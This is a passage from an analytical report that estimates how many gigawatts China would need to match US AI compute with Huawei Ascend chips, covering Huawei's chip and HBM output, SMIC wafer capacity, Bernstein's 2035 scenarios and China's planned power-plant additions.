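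Few published estimates cover the whole country. Bernstein's is the best known, and it projects that China will catch up with the United States by 2035. But the published summaries of its model don't include the number of gigawatts that would take.

### One year of Nvidia chips

A single year's output is the easiest national target to work through. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, and Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascends worth 880,000 H100e, or 0.59 each. A CloudMatrix 384 draws 1.46 kW per chip, going by the figures from Tom's Hardware. The rest is own arithmetic:

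- Ascends needed: 23 million ÷ 0.587 = 39.2 million
- IT power: 39.2 million × 1.46 kW = 57 GW
- Facility power: 57 × 1.25 = 71 GW

The 57 GW estimate combines the 910C's power with the average compute of a mix that is mostly 950s, which is lower than the 910C's. Epoch AI's 1.5 million Ascends are 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT, and only the 910C goes into a CloudMatrix. If each 950 draws 1.56 kW, as estimated earlier, the mix averages 1.53 kW per chip and the total rises to 60 GW.

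Epoch AI estimates that the foreign memory Huawei stockpiled for the 910C will run out this year, so a buildout starting now would have to rely on the 950. Each 950 is worth about 0.51 H100e, so China would need 45.5 million of them, which would draw 71 GW. They would draw 82 GW at the 1.8 kW per chip that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's next building at Horinger.

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would draw about 12 GW if each used 2.0 kW, as in a GB200 rack. That is slightly low because some of the chips are Rubins. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e in FP8 and a Rubin as about 8.4, so an average of 3.9 H100e per chip implies that just under a quarter of them, about 1.4 million, are Rubins. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, a November 2026 commentary by Heffernan, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 180 to 220 kW for a rack of 72 Rubins, which would bring Nvidia's total to about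 13 GW. That rack estimate is lower than the 224 to 278 kW estimated earlier from chip ratings, and using it would make every power ratio against Rubin between a tenth and a half higher.

China would therefore need 4.6 to 5.5 times as much power as Nvidia's customers to match their compute, compared with 3.3 times for the Atlas 950 against Blackwell Ultra in FP8. The ratio is higher because Huawei's disadvantage is greatest against Rubins, which make up less than a quarter of Nvidia's chips this year but about half of the compute.

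The table repeats the calculation on other bases. The FP16, FP4 and memory rows use the same split between Blackwells and Rubins. All results are this report's own calculations.

| Huawei chip and basis of comparison | Ascends needed | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 mix, H100e | 39 million | 60 GW | 75 GW |
| 910C, H100e | 29 million | 42 GW | 53 GW |
| 910C, FP16 on both sides | 22 million | 31 GW | 39 GW |
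| 910C, FP8 on both sides | 58 million | 85 GW | 106 GW |
| 950, FP8 | 46 million | 71 GW | 89 GW |
| 950, FP4 | 55 million | 85 GW | 106 GW |
| 950DT, memory bandwidth | 17 million | 26 GW | 32 GW |
| 950, FP8, training at 90% of US realized performance | 51 million | 79 GW | 99 GW |
| 950, FP8, training at 50% | 91 million | 142 GW | 178 GW |
| 950, FP8, inference at 150% | 30 million | 47 GW | 59 GW |

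Matching US AI compute with 910Cs would take 31 to 85 GW, depending only on the number format. Most of Rubin's extra speed comes from short formats. Heffernan puts a Rubin rack at 288 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit, less than twice the speed of a Blackwell rack, while in FP8 it is more than three times as fast as Blackwell. A Chinese lab that needed 16-bit arithmetic would therefore face a much smaller gap than one training in FP8, but few large developers still train mainly in 16-bit.

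If China used half of the matched compute for training and half for inference, it would need about 63 to 95 GW, based on the 950 rows. The low end assumes that Ascends reach 90% of the US level in training, and the high end assumes 50%. Both assume 150% of the US level in inference.

The 39 million chips are 26 times Huawei's expected output for 2026. That output would draw about 2.3 GW.

By the earlier estimate, the United States itself gains at least 19 million H100e from Nvidia's and Google's 2026 chips. Matching that with Ascend 950s would take about 59 GW instead of 71 GW.

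### The installed stock

The United States had about 14.4 million H100e at the end of 2025. To match it, China would need 24.5 million Ascends of the 2026 mix, which would draw 36 GW at the CloudMatrix's power per chip. If it used only Ascend 950s, it would need 28.5 million, drawing 45 GW. Subtracting the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China would lower both estimates by about an eighth.

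The American chips alone would draw about 16 GW, the 22 GW of facility power estimated earlier divided by a PUE of 1.4. The power ratio for the stock is thus only 2.3 to 2.8, about half the ratio for this year's chips, because much of the stock is older and less efficient. Bernstein assumes that Chinese chips are a quarter as efficient, which would put the requirement at 63 GW. That fourfold ratio looks too high for the 2025 stock and too low for 2026 chips.

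Bernstein's own count of US compute gives a similar answer. If its 35 zettaFLOP/s is in FP8, matching it with Atlas 950s, which deliver 0.64 zettaFLOP/s per gigawatt, would take 55 GW. This is more than 45 GW because Bernstein's count is higher.

Adding 2026's chips brings the US total to at least 33 million H100e, which China would need 83 to 103 GW to match. A national estimate made in early 2026 was too low by half within a year.

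These totals are based on installed chips and don't account for how many are in use. If 40% of US chips were operating at any moment and a much larger Chinese fleet stayed at the 20% that ChinaTalk assumes for the current one, every figure in this section would double. But a fleet that large would presumably be better managed.

### What 2030 might look like

Estimating the power China would need to match the United States in a future year requires forecasting how much the United States will build, and forecasters disagree more about that than about chips.

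Bernstein's base case has the IT load of all US data centers, including ordinary cloud servers, rising from 34 GW in 2025 to 149 GW in 2030, according to *伯恩斯坦预计AI数据中心建设将带动美国电力需求到2030年前复合年增4%* (2026), an AI-generated summary by the Chinese financial site 金融界. AI chips accounted for about 16 GW of the 2025 load, a little under half. If their share rises to half, AI will use about 75 GW in 2030. If AI accounts for all the growth, it will use about 131 GW.

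Knight reports in *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects US data centers to take 12% of the country's electricity by 2030, up from 5.9%. Heffernan gives US demand in 2025 as 4,536 TWh. If that grows by the 4% a year Bernstein expects, 12% would be about 660 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 75 GW. Data centers running at 60–80% of capacity would need 94 to 126 GW of capacity to draw that much. If half of that capacity is for AI and the PUE is 1.25, the AI equipment would account for 38 to 50 GW (own arithmetic).

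The table applies two power ratios to these forecasts. In the constant case, Chinese equipment keeps needing 4 times as much power as American equipment. In the narrowing case, the ratio falls steadily from 4 today to 2 in 2035, as Bernstein assumes, and is about 2.9 in 2030.

| US AI capacity in 2030 (IT power) | Constant ratio of 4 | Narrowing to 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 to 50 GW, from BloombergNEF | 150 to 200 GW | 110 to 150 GW |
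| 75 GW, from Bernstein, half for AI | 300 GW | 220 GW |
| 131 GW, from Bernstein, AI takes all growth | 520 GW | 385 GW |

The top row is probably too low. US AI data centers will already have 33 to 43 GW of facility power at the end of 2026, or roughly 24 to 31 GW of IT power, and their capacity has been doubling every year. For the top row to be right, the next doubling would have to take four years.

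Bernstein's forecast may also be too high because the power may not arrive in time. It requires about 144 GW of new facility power by 2030. CITIC Securities, a brokerage cited in the same Chinese summary, reports 71.7 GW of US data centers under construction but only 25.2 GW of new grid capacity expected in 2027 and 2028. Bernstein's electricity forecast also suggests slower progress, with annual US demand growing by about 1,000 TWh from 2025 to 2030 and data centers taking more than half of the increase. But 144 GW running at 60–80% of capacity would use 755 to 1,010 TWh a year, which is most or all of that increase. Either much of the capacity opens only in 2030, or Bernstein expects much of it to stand idle.

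The narrowing column is also a best case. China would have to buy the matching equipment over several years, so much of it would date from before the ratio fell to 2.9. Even if Bernstein's forecast came true, the average for the fleet would lie between the two columns. If the ratio instead rose toward the 7 that the Atlas 950 needs against Rubin, the middle row would be about 520 GW.

The chip forecasts imply a similar amount of power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, when Huawei's main chip should be the Ascend 960, equal to about one H100e. If each 960 draws about 2.2 kW including its share of the system, as the Atlas 960E estimate implies, the 99 million needed to match that one year of shipments would draw about 220 GW. For comparison, The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* reports that China plans to add 1,500 GW of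 generating capacity of all kinds from 2026 to 2030.

### Bernstein's 2035 scenarios

*Can China achieve AI supremacy?* reports that, in Bernstein's March 2026 model, China could match US compute by 2035 with nearly $1 trillion of spending on AI data centers. In an "aggressive, power-constrained" scenario, China could have more than three times as much compute as the US. This scenario seems to assume that electricity, rather than chips, limits what each country can build, which would favor China because it adds over 500 GW of generating capacity a year.

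The power China would need is the US total multiplied by the power ratio, so it doesn't depend on the number format. BloombergNEF forecasts 194 GW of US data centers in 2035, about half of which will train and run AI models, according to ITdaily's *AI data centers could consume a fifth of all US power*. At a PUE of 1.25, that leaves 78 GW of IT power for AI. Bernstein expects Chinese chips to be a little over half as efficient as American ones by then, so matching US compute would take about 155 GW, and reaching three times US compute would take about 465 GW. If Chinese chips stayed at a quarter of US efficiency, the figures would be 310 and 930 GW (own arithmetic).

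The US forecast is the least certain part of this estimate. BloombergNEF's 194 GW is 83% higher than its forecast from the previous December, so the same calculation half a year earlier would have put the power China needs for parity at 85 GW.

Bernstein reportedly also puts China at 1,936 zettaFLOP/s in 2035. *Can China achieve AI supremacy?* doesn't include this figure, so the figure's scenario and number format are uncertain. The table shows the IT power needed to supply that much compute in each format, with today's Atlas 950 and with chips 7 and 21 times as efficient. Chinese chips would need a 7-fold gain to reach half of US efficiency by 2035 if American chips improved by 15% a year, and a 21-fold gain if they improved by 30% a year.

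| Number format | Atlas 950 today | 7 times as efficient | 21 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | about 5,500 GW | 790 GW | 260 GW |
| FP8 | about 3,000 GW | 430 GW | 145 GW |
| FP4 | about 1,500 GW | 215 GW | 70 GW |

The 1,936 zettaFLOP/s figure is probably in FP8, which best fits Bernstein's scenarios and also fits its count of present-day US compute. In FP8, that much compute would take 145 GW with fast progress, close to the 155 GW for parity, or 430 GW with slow progress, close to the 465 GW for triple the US total. The power alone doesn't show which scenario the figure belongs to.

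Growth rates make it slightly more likely that 1,936 zettaFLOP/s is the parity figure. In that case, the United States would have the same amount in 2035, 55 times its present 35. If it is the figure for the aggressive scenario, the United States would have less than 645, or at most about 18 times its present amount. The US stock should more than double in 2026 alone, so growing only 18-fold in nine years would mean a sharp slowdown. But a model in which American companies run short of electricity would include such a slowdown.

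Bernstein's $1 trillion budget for matching the United States is harder to make sense of, because matching one year of Nvidia chips would cost more than that at today's prices. Epoch AI thinks $20,000 is a reasonable guess for the price of an Ascend 950DT. At that price, the 45.5 million chips needed to match Nvidia's 2026 output would cost $0.9 trillion. According to ChinaTalk figures that Heffernan cites, Chinese data centers cost $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt to build. That would add $0.4 trillion to $0.6 trillion, depending on whether the price is per megawatt of IT or facility power.

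Bernstein's own forecast for 2027 also makes the sum look small. Its analysts expect Chinese firms to spend $147 billion on AI that year, according to The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*, less than Amazon alone is expected to spend on all its capital projects. Even if spending never rose above that level, it would total $1.3 trillion from 2027 through 2035. If the nearly $1 trillion is a cumulative total, China would catch up by spending less than it is already on course to spend. Bernstein may mean spending per year by 2035, or spending beyond current plans, or it may expect the cost of compute to fall very quickly. Spending per year seems the most plausible reading, but the summaries don't make this clear.

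### Other national figures

*AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, a newsletter article on Chinese technology by ruima, reports that the investment bank Macquarie expects the AI power China needs through 2030 to equal 1–5% of the generating capacity China added over the past five years. The equivalent figure for the United States is 50–70%. Macquarie's forecast for China covers the power its AI sector will need, not the power it would take to match the United States.

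If each country had added as much capacity in all five years as it did in 2024 (429 GW in China and 51 GW in the United States), these shares would mean that China's AI needs roughly 21 to 107 GW and America's 128 to 179 GW. Both ranges are upper limits, because additions in earlier years were smaller in China and no larger in the United States. The American range is close to the 144 GW of new facility power in Bernstein's forecast. If China filled its share with domestic equipment that needs 4 times as much power for the same compute, it would get between 3% and 21% as much new compute as the United States (own arithmetic).

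People often cite the low Macquarie percentage as evidence that China has power to spare, which is true at the scale of demand Macquarie expects. Matching US compute would take much more power, and a forecast of China's actual demand can't show whether the grid could supply it.

In a translated piece in the same article, the Chinese firm Weijin Research says that China uses about 140% more electricity per operation than the United States, which appears to be a slip. Weijin uses the familiar figures for the CloudMatrix and the GB200, which give a ratio of 2.3, or 130% more electricity. At its prices of 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9.1 cents in the United States, the Chinese electricity bill per operation is about 140% of the American one, or 40% more. Using 140% as a power ratio of 1.4 would understate China's national requirement by about 40%.

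The next table sets the national figures side by side.

| Target | Source of the inputs | Chinese IT power |
|---|---|---|
| US stock, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 36 to 45 GW |
| Nvidia's output, 2026 | Epoch AI | 60 to 71 GW |
| US stock, end of 2026 | Epoch AI | 83 to 103 GW |
| Nvidia's output, 2028 | Epoch AI | about 220 GW |
| US stock, 2030, narrowing ratio | Bernstein | 220 to 385 GW |
| US stock, 2030, constant ratio | Bernstein | 300 to 520 GW |
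| US stock, 2035, parity | Bernstein, BloombergNEF | 155 to 310 GW |
| Three times the US stock, 2035 | Bernstein, BloombergNEF | 465 to 930 GW |
| China's own expected AI need to 2030 | Macquarie | at most 21 to 107 GW, facility power |

Parity appears to need less power in 2035 than in 2030 only because the 2030 rows use Bernstein's forecast of US data centers and the 2035 rows use BloombergNEF's. Bernstein expects the United States to have almost as much capacity in 2030 (149 GW of IT power, or 186 GW with cooling and losses) as BloombergNEF expects in 2035. On Bernstein's forecast, parity in 2035 would take 150 to 260 GW at a power ratio of 2, and 300 to 520 GW at a ratio of 4, even if the United States built nothing after 2030.

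## How many chips do the estimates assume, and can China make them?

Every gigawatt estimate for China assumes that there are enough chips to use the power. To match the AI chips Nvidia will ship in 2026, China would need about 45 million Ascend 950s, but Huawei will make only about 1.5 million Ascends of all types this year. Huawei's chips would draw about 2.3 GW, and chips from other Chinese designers perhaps another 0.6 to 1.1 GW. Memory limits Huawei's output now, but even with unlimited memory, China's advanced factories couldn't make enough processors. Power figures in this section are IT power unless otherwise noted.

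### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make nearly twice the 800,000 Ascend chips it made in 2025. The 2026 chips would provide less than 4% of the compute Nvidia will ship that year, or 6% at the extremes of the uncertainty range.

The 2026 estimate starts from the supply of memory, because each version of Huawei's Ascend chip needs a different kind. Epoch AI estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips it could make with that. The table's compute and power columns are this report's own calculations, assuming 1.46 kW for each 910C and 1.56 kW for each 950.

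| Chip | Source of its memory | Chips | H100e | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1.2 GW |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 340,000 | 0.6 GW |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 0.4 GW |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0.1 GW |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 2.3 GW |

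Together, these chips have less compute than Colossus 2 had in August, and they would draw about 2.4 times as much power.

A third of the chips, which provide 43% of the compute, use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the stockpile of that memory is nearly gone. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of it before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or about 166 million gigabytes at 16 GB a stack. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei used about 122 million of those gigabytes on the chips it made in late 2024 and 2025. The remaining 45 million would support 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei also used smuggled HBM in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

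The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the result speculative.

Half of this year's chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for processing users' prompts. They read memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, which matters for estimates that match US chips by memory bandwidth. The Atlas 950 needs only 1.3 times as much power as Blackwell Ultra for the same bandwidth, but that figure applies to 950DTs, and Huawei will make only 320,000 of those. If the 950PR draws as much power per chip as the 950DT, its ratio is about 3.2.

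### Cambricon and the other designers

Several other Chinese companies design AI chips. *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, cites figures from the market research firm IDC for the first half of the year. Companies shipped 2.008 million AI chips in China, of which Nvidia supplied 678,000 and Huawei 572,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

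Those four companies together shipped about 380,000 chips, two thirds as many as Huawei, but they add much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces about 80% of Chinese AI compute, so the others would add about 220,000 H100e this year, which would draw roughly 0.6 GW at Huawei's efficiency. An estimate based on the number of chips, assuming each draws as much power as an Ascend, is about 1.1 GW (own arithmetic).

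Some of their growth may displace Huawei's, because they need the same scarce HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. Competition for processor factories may also increase. US rules announced in November will bar Chinese chip designers from using foreign manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*.

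### How memory wafers become AI chips

HBM starts as ordinary memory chips, called DRAM dies, which CXMT prints on silicon wafers. The manufacturer thins the wafer, cuts it into separate dies and stacks eight or more of them, with vertical connections running through the stack. A packaging company then mounts several stacks beside the processor dies, four in the case of the 950DT.

Each step loses some of the product, and the yield is the share that is usable. Some dies have defects, one bad die or connection can ruin a stack, and a failed package wastes every good part inside it.

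Epoch AI models this process starting from the number of wafers. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will start 30,000 a month in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch treats these as year-end rates and assumes that chips take five months to finish after their wafers are started, so chips finished in 2026 come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026.

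If CXMT expanded steadily, those were about 100,000 wafers, whereas multiplying the December rate by twelve would give 360,000. The rest of the calculation can be roughly reconstructed (own arithmetic):

- Huawei's 75% share of CXMT's wafers: 75,000
- With XMC, a smaller maker that produces a tenth as much HBM and sells it all to Huawei: 85,000
- 240,000 finished 950DTs ÷ 85,000 wafers = 2.8 chips per wafer
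- 2.8 chips × 4 stacks × 8 dies = about 90 memory dies per wafer

If each die measured 120 square millimeters, a wafer would hold a little over 500, and fewer than one in five would end up in a working Ascend. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* similarly puts the usable share of CXMT's HBM3 at a fifth, though the match is only approximate because the die size is an assumption.

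Even 240,000 may be too many. Downing wrote in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it (*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, 2026).

Better yields could raise output faster than new factories. If CXMT and its partners tripled the usable share of their HBM to about 55%, the same wafers would supply enough for 720,000 chips. CXMT could also convert ordinary memory capacity, since HBM takes less than 9% of its wafers this year. That would require specialized tools to drill and fill HBM's vertical connections.

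Huawei is also working on its own HBM design, which it will present at a conference in February 2027. World Journal's *華為研發新HBM晶片 標榜性能超越韓廠* reports that the design has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the latest Korean HBM4. Engineers would make it by bonding five whole wafers together and cutting them up afterward. Bad dies can't be removed before stacking, so losses multiply. If 90% of the dies on each wafer were good, only 59% of the finished stacks would be (own arithmetic).

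### Could the processor factories keep up?

SMIC makes the 950's processor dies, and their size strongly affects yield. Defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one:

**Yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)**

Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of 137-square-millimeter smartphone chips work. At the same defect density, 35% of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimeter dies would work, as would 18% of 665-square-millimeter dies, the size used in the Ascend 910C. Each Ascend chip needs two dies, so a wafer would provide about 25 Ascend 950s or 7 Ascend 910Cs. A 950 does less arithmetic than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s would provide more than twice as much compute (own arithmetic).

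The true yield may be lower. Heffernan cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that SMIC's 7-nanometer yield was 26% in September 2026, compared with 90% at TSMC.

At yields of 26% to 35%, this year's 950s need about 4,000 to 5,000 wafers a month, well within SMIC's capacity. In the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast 60,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called those figures conservative. Their estimate that 20,000 wafers could produce millions of Ascend dies a month is too high, because even without defects, that many wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size.

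Matching Nvidia would take far more. The table shows what is needed to make 45 million Ascend 950s in a year, assuming all are 950DTs with the smaller 96 GB of memory. The figures exclude losses in packaging the processors, and the last column is this report's own calculation.

| | China at the end of 2026 | Needed to match Nvidia's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Ascends per year | 1.5 million | 45 million |
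| Advanced processor wafers per month | about 60,000, for all customers | 150,000 to 200,000 |
| HBM wafers per month | about 33,000 | 380,000 if 60% of dies were usable, 1.35 million at the current yield |

SMIC would need two and a half to more than three times its entire advanced capacity, even if it made no smartphone chips. The memory shortfall is even larger. At the current yield, making HBM for Huawei would take nearly 1.4 million wafers a month, which is what some analysts expect the entire Chinese DRAM industry to produce at the end of 2030.

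Doubling SMIC's capacity would therefore not be enough. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes a strategy in which SMIC doubles its wafer output and Huawei uses smaller dies and advanced packaging, which would give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes. Whether SMIC can expand that quickly is disputed. Hindustan Times says its capacity is limited and its expansion slow, mainly because it struggles to buy high-end tools. Patel and colleagues point out that Huawei is also building its own factories.

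### Forecasts and how they turned out

Published forecasts of Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026 differed by a factor of four or more.

| Forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025, all Chinese makers | 200,000 | none | none |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | under 1 million without more foreign HBM | none |
| The same, with unlimited memory | 1.2 million | over 5 million | none |
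| McGuire, median case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | none |

The most optimistic case assumes that Huawei has enough memory for every processor die. The resulting five million 910Cs would draw about 7.3 GW and provide about 4 million H100e of compute, a sixth of Nvidia's 2026 output (own arithmetic). Patel and colleagues used this case to measure what the export controls had prevented. They expected CXMT to supply only about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of these chips, which need eight stacks each.

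Patel and colleagues seem to have been right about HBM but wrong about the total number of chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in six months, according to IDC. The difference between that figure and their estimate comes largely from the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models and for running them at large scale, and they didn't expect half of Huawei's output to use it.

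McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, projected that Huawei would produce about 5% of Nvidia's compute in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 in his high case. In his median case, the share is under 3% and falls to 1% by 2027.

The median case assumed too few chips for 2025. It used 400,000, the top of the public estimates, but Huawei now appears to have made about twice that many. McGuire also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, whereas Patel and colleagues give 805,000 for that year and a similarly low range only for 2026.

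McGuire's 4% for 2026 has held up, partly because his figures for Ascend and Nvidia chips were both too high. His 2 million Ascends would provide about 1.3 million H100e, 50% more than Epoch AI now expects. His 4% share therefore implies about 32 million H100e for Nvidia, compared with Epoch AI's 23 million. His 2% for 2027 may come a year too early, because it implies around 100 million H100e from Nvidia, which Epoch AI expects only in 2028.

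To reach 1.5 million chips this year, Huawei has to ship 928,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. That seems possible, since the 950PR only entered mass production early in the year and Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter. Huawei's revenue forecast also supports the estimate, though less strongly. Huawei expected AI chip sales of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Revenue would grow 60% and the number of chips 88%, so the average price would have to fall from about $9,400 to $8,000. A shift to chips with cheaper memory could explain the drop. If the average price stayed the same, Huawei would sell about 1.3 million chips.

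None of these revisions changes the power figure much. McGuire's high case for 2027 is 4 million Ascend 950s, which would draw about 6 GW, less than a tenth of the power needed to match one year of Nvidia's output.

### Output through 2030

After this year Huawei can't count on the stockpile. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. At the 2.2 kW per H100e estimated earlier for the Ascend 960, that would draw about 2.2 GW, no more than its 2026 output. Chips without HBM would add to that, but Huawei's roadmap includes no more of them.

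China's chip output barely changes in gigawatts even though its HBM production grows quickly, because most of this year's chips use memory other than Chinese HBM. Counting only the compute China could build with its own HBM, Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times as large in 2026 and about 100 times as large in 2028. Over that period, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM falls from 73 times to 11 times, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of HBM rises from 2.7 times to 9 times. Huawei would need more processor silicon from SMIC to put more compute beside each gigabyte.

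The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also expects limited growth in Chinese-designed compute. It forecasts that China will have access to 8.8 million H100e in 2027, about 65% of it on US-designed chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That leaves about 3.1 million H100e on other chips, presumably Chinese. ChinaTalk counted about 0.9 million H100e on Chinese-designed chips at the end of 2025, and this year's output adds about 1.1 million. To reach 3.1 million, Chinese designers would need to add about 1.1 million in 2027, the same as this year (own arithmetic).

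In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese memory makers produce 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s, or 12–18% of what Nvidia should produce in 2028. This estimate is much rougher than the near-term ones because it assumes that all the chips are Ascend 980s, for which Huawei has published no specifications.

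Those chips would draw about 26 to 40 GW if Huawei's efficiency stayed at the Atlas 960E's level, and less if it improved (own arithmetic). One year's output would then roughly equal the combined compute of all AI chips in the United States at the end of 2025. But matching the US stock in 2030 would take 220 to 520 GW.

Smuggling would have to reach an implausible scale for China to achieve such volumes sooner. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers could supply, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would make about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output. These chips would draw about 24 GW.

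### How much data-center capacity the chips can fill

Heffernan estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-center capacity by the end of 2026, which he puts at 32 GW. He uses the estimate in a commentary on a trading-news site to argue that energy will decide the AI race and that the United States needs a federal energy plan. But the estimate is consistent with Huawei's chip numbers, since its 2.3 million chips from 2025 and 2026 would draw about 3.4 GW at the CloudMatrix's 1.46 kW per chip, or 10.5% of 32 GW.

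The 32 GW capacity figure also looks about right. The energy consultancy Rystad expects 60 GW by 2030, nearly double the current level, according to Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?*. If the 32 GW includes cooling and electrical losses, the chips' share rises to about 13% at a PUE of 1.25. The share is lower if many of this year's chips are still in warehouses or in transit.

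Huawei's chips take up a tenth of the 32 GW, and ordinary servers and foreign AI chips fill much of the rest. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Adding those and roughly 1 GW of chips from the smaller Chinese designers to Huawei's would bring AI chips to nearly a fifth of the 32 GW, not counting Nvidia chips that China bought legally.

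## How do the estimates compare with the power and data centers China plans to add?

Matching one year of Nvidia's chips with Huawei equipment would use about as much electricity as China added to its total generation in 2025. Matching all US AI compute in 2030 would take at least three fifths of the growth in total electricity use that China expects over five years. China's grid can therefore absorb the smaller targets much more easily than the largest one. Power figures for the matching estimates are IT power unless otherwise noted.

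### New power plants and the electricity they supply

China had 3,891 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025, up 16.1% from a year earlier, according to the annual report of the statistics bureau (国家统计局), *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026). Bloomberg's *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026) puts the year's additions at 543 GW. Under *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, the government's power-system plan for 2026 to 2030, capacity should reach 5,400 GW by 2030, about 1,500 GW more than in 2025. This increase exceeds the installed capacity of the European Union, as Yew and Wen point out in *China’s electricity advantage in the AI race* (2026).

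These are nameplate figures, meaning the plants' maximum output. Actual output is lower because solar panels produce nothing at night, nor wind turbines in calm weather, and many coal plants run well below their limit. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 22% of the year's electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026).

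The capacity factor, a plant's average output as a share of its nameplate capacity, converts between capacity and output. The table's capacity and output figures come from the statistics bureau, and the other columns are this report's calculations. The capacity factors use the average of each source's capacity at the start and end of the year.

| Source | Capacity, end of 2025 | Added in 2025 | Output in 2025 | Capacity factor | Average output of the added plants |
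|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1,202 GW | 314 GW | 1,173 TWh | 13% | 40 GW |
| Wind | 640 GW | 119 GW | 1,128 TWh | 22% | 26 GW |
| Thermal, mostly coal | 1,539 GW | 91 GW | 6,327 TWh | 48% | 44 GW |
| Hydro | 448 GW | 13 GW | 1,462 TWh | 38% | 5 GW |
| Nuclear | 62 GW | 2 GW | 485 TWh | 90% | 1.5 GW |
| Total | 3,891 GW | 539 GW | 10,575 TWh | 33% | 117 GW |

If the new plants ran as much as the existing ones, they would generate about 1,030 TWh a year, an average of 117 GW. Actual generation rose by only 484 TWh, an average of 55 GW, or about a tenth of the added nameplate capacity. The gap is partly because plants that opened late in the year, such as a solar farm that opened in November, produced little in 2025. It is mainly because China didn't need the extra coal power. Growth in wind, solar, hydro and nuclear output more than covered the growth in demand, so thermal output fell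 by 0.7% even though thermal capacity grew by 6.3%.

Du Zhongming of the National Energy Administration expects China's electricity consumption to rise by about 600 TWh a year for the next five years, according to Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026). By 2030 that adds up to 3,000 TWh a year, or an average of about 340 GW, from 1,500 GW of new nameplate capacity. Consumption was 10,368 TWh in 2025, according to 中国信息报 (2026), the statistics bureau's newspaper, so it would reach almost 13,400 TWh in 2030. The Daily Star reports a similar Bernstein forecast of 13,500 TWh.

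Official targets also show roughly where the 3,000 TWh would come from. According to China Policy's *15th 5-year plan for renewables shifts focus from capacity to consumption*, wind and solar capacity should grow by about 960 GW and produce over 4,000 TWh in 2030, up from 2,300 TWh in 2025. Nuclear capacity should rise from 62 GW to about 110 GW, which would add about 375 TWh at a 90% capacity factor. The government also wants half of all electricity to come from non-fossil sources, up from 42.3%. If these targets are met, coal and gas would supply about 690 TWh of the growth, and hydropower and smaller sources about 240 TWh (own arithmetic).

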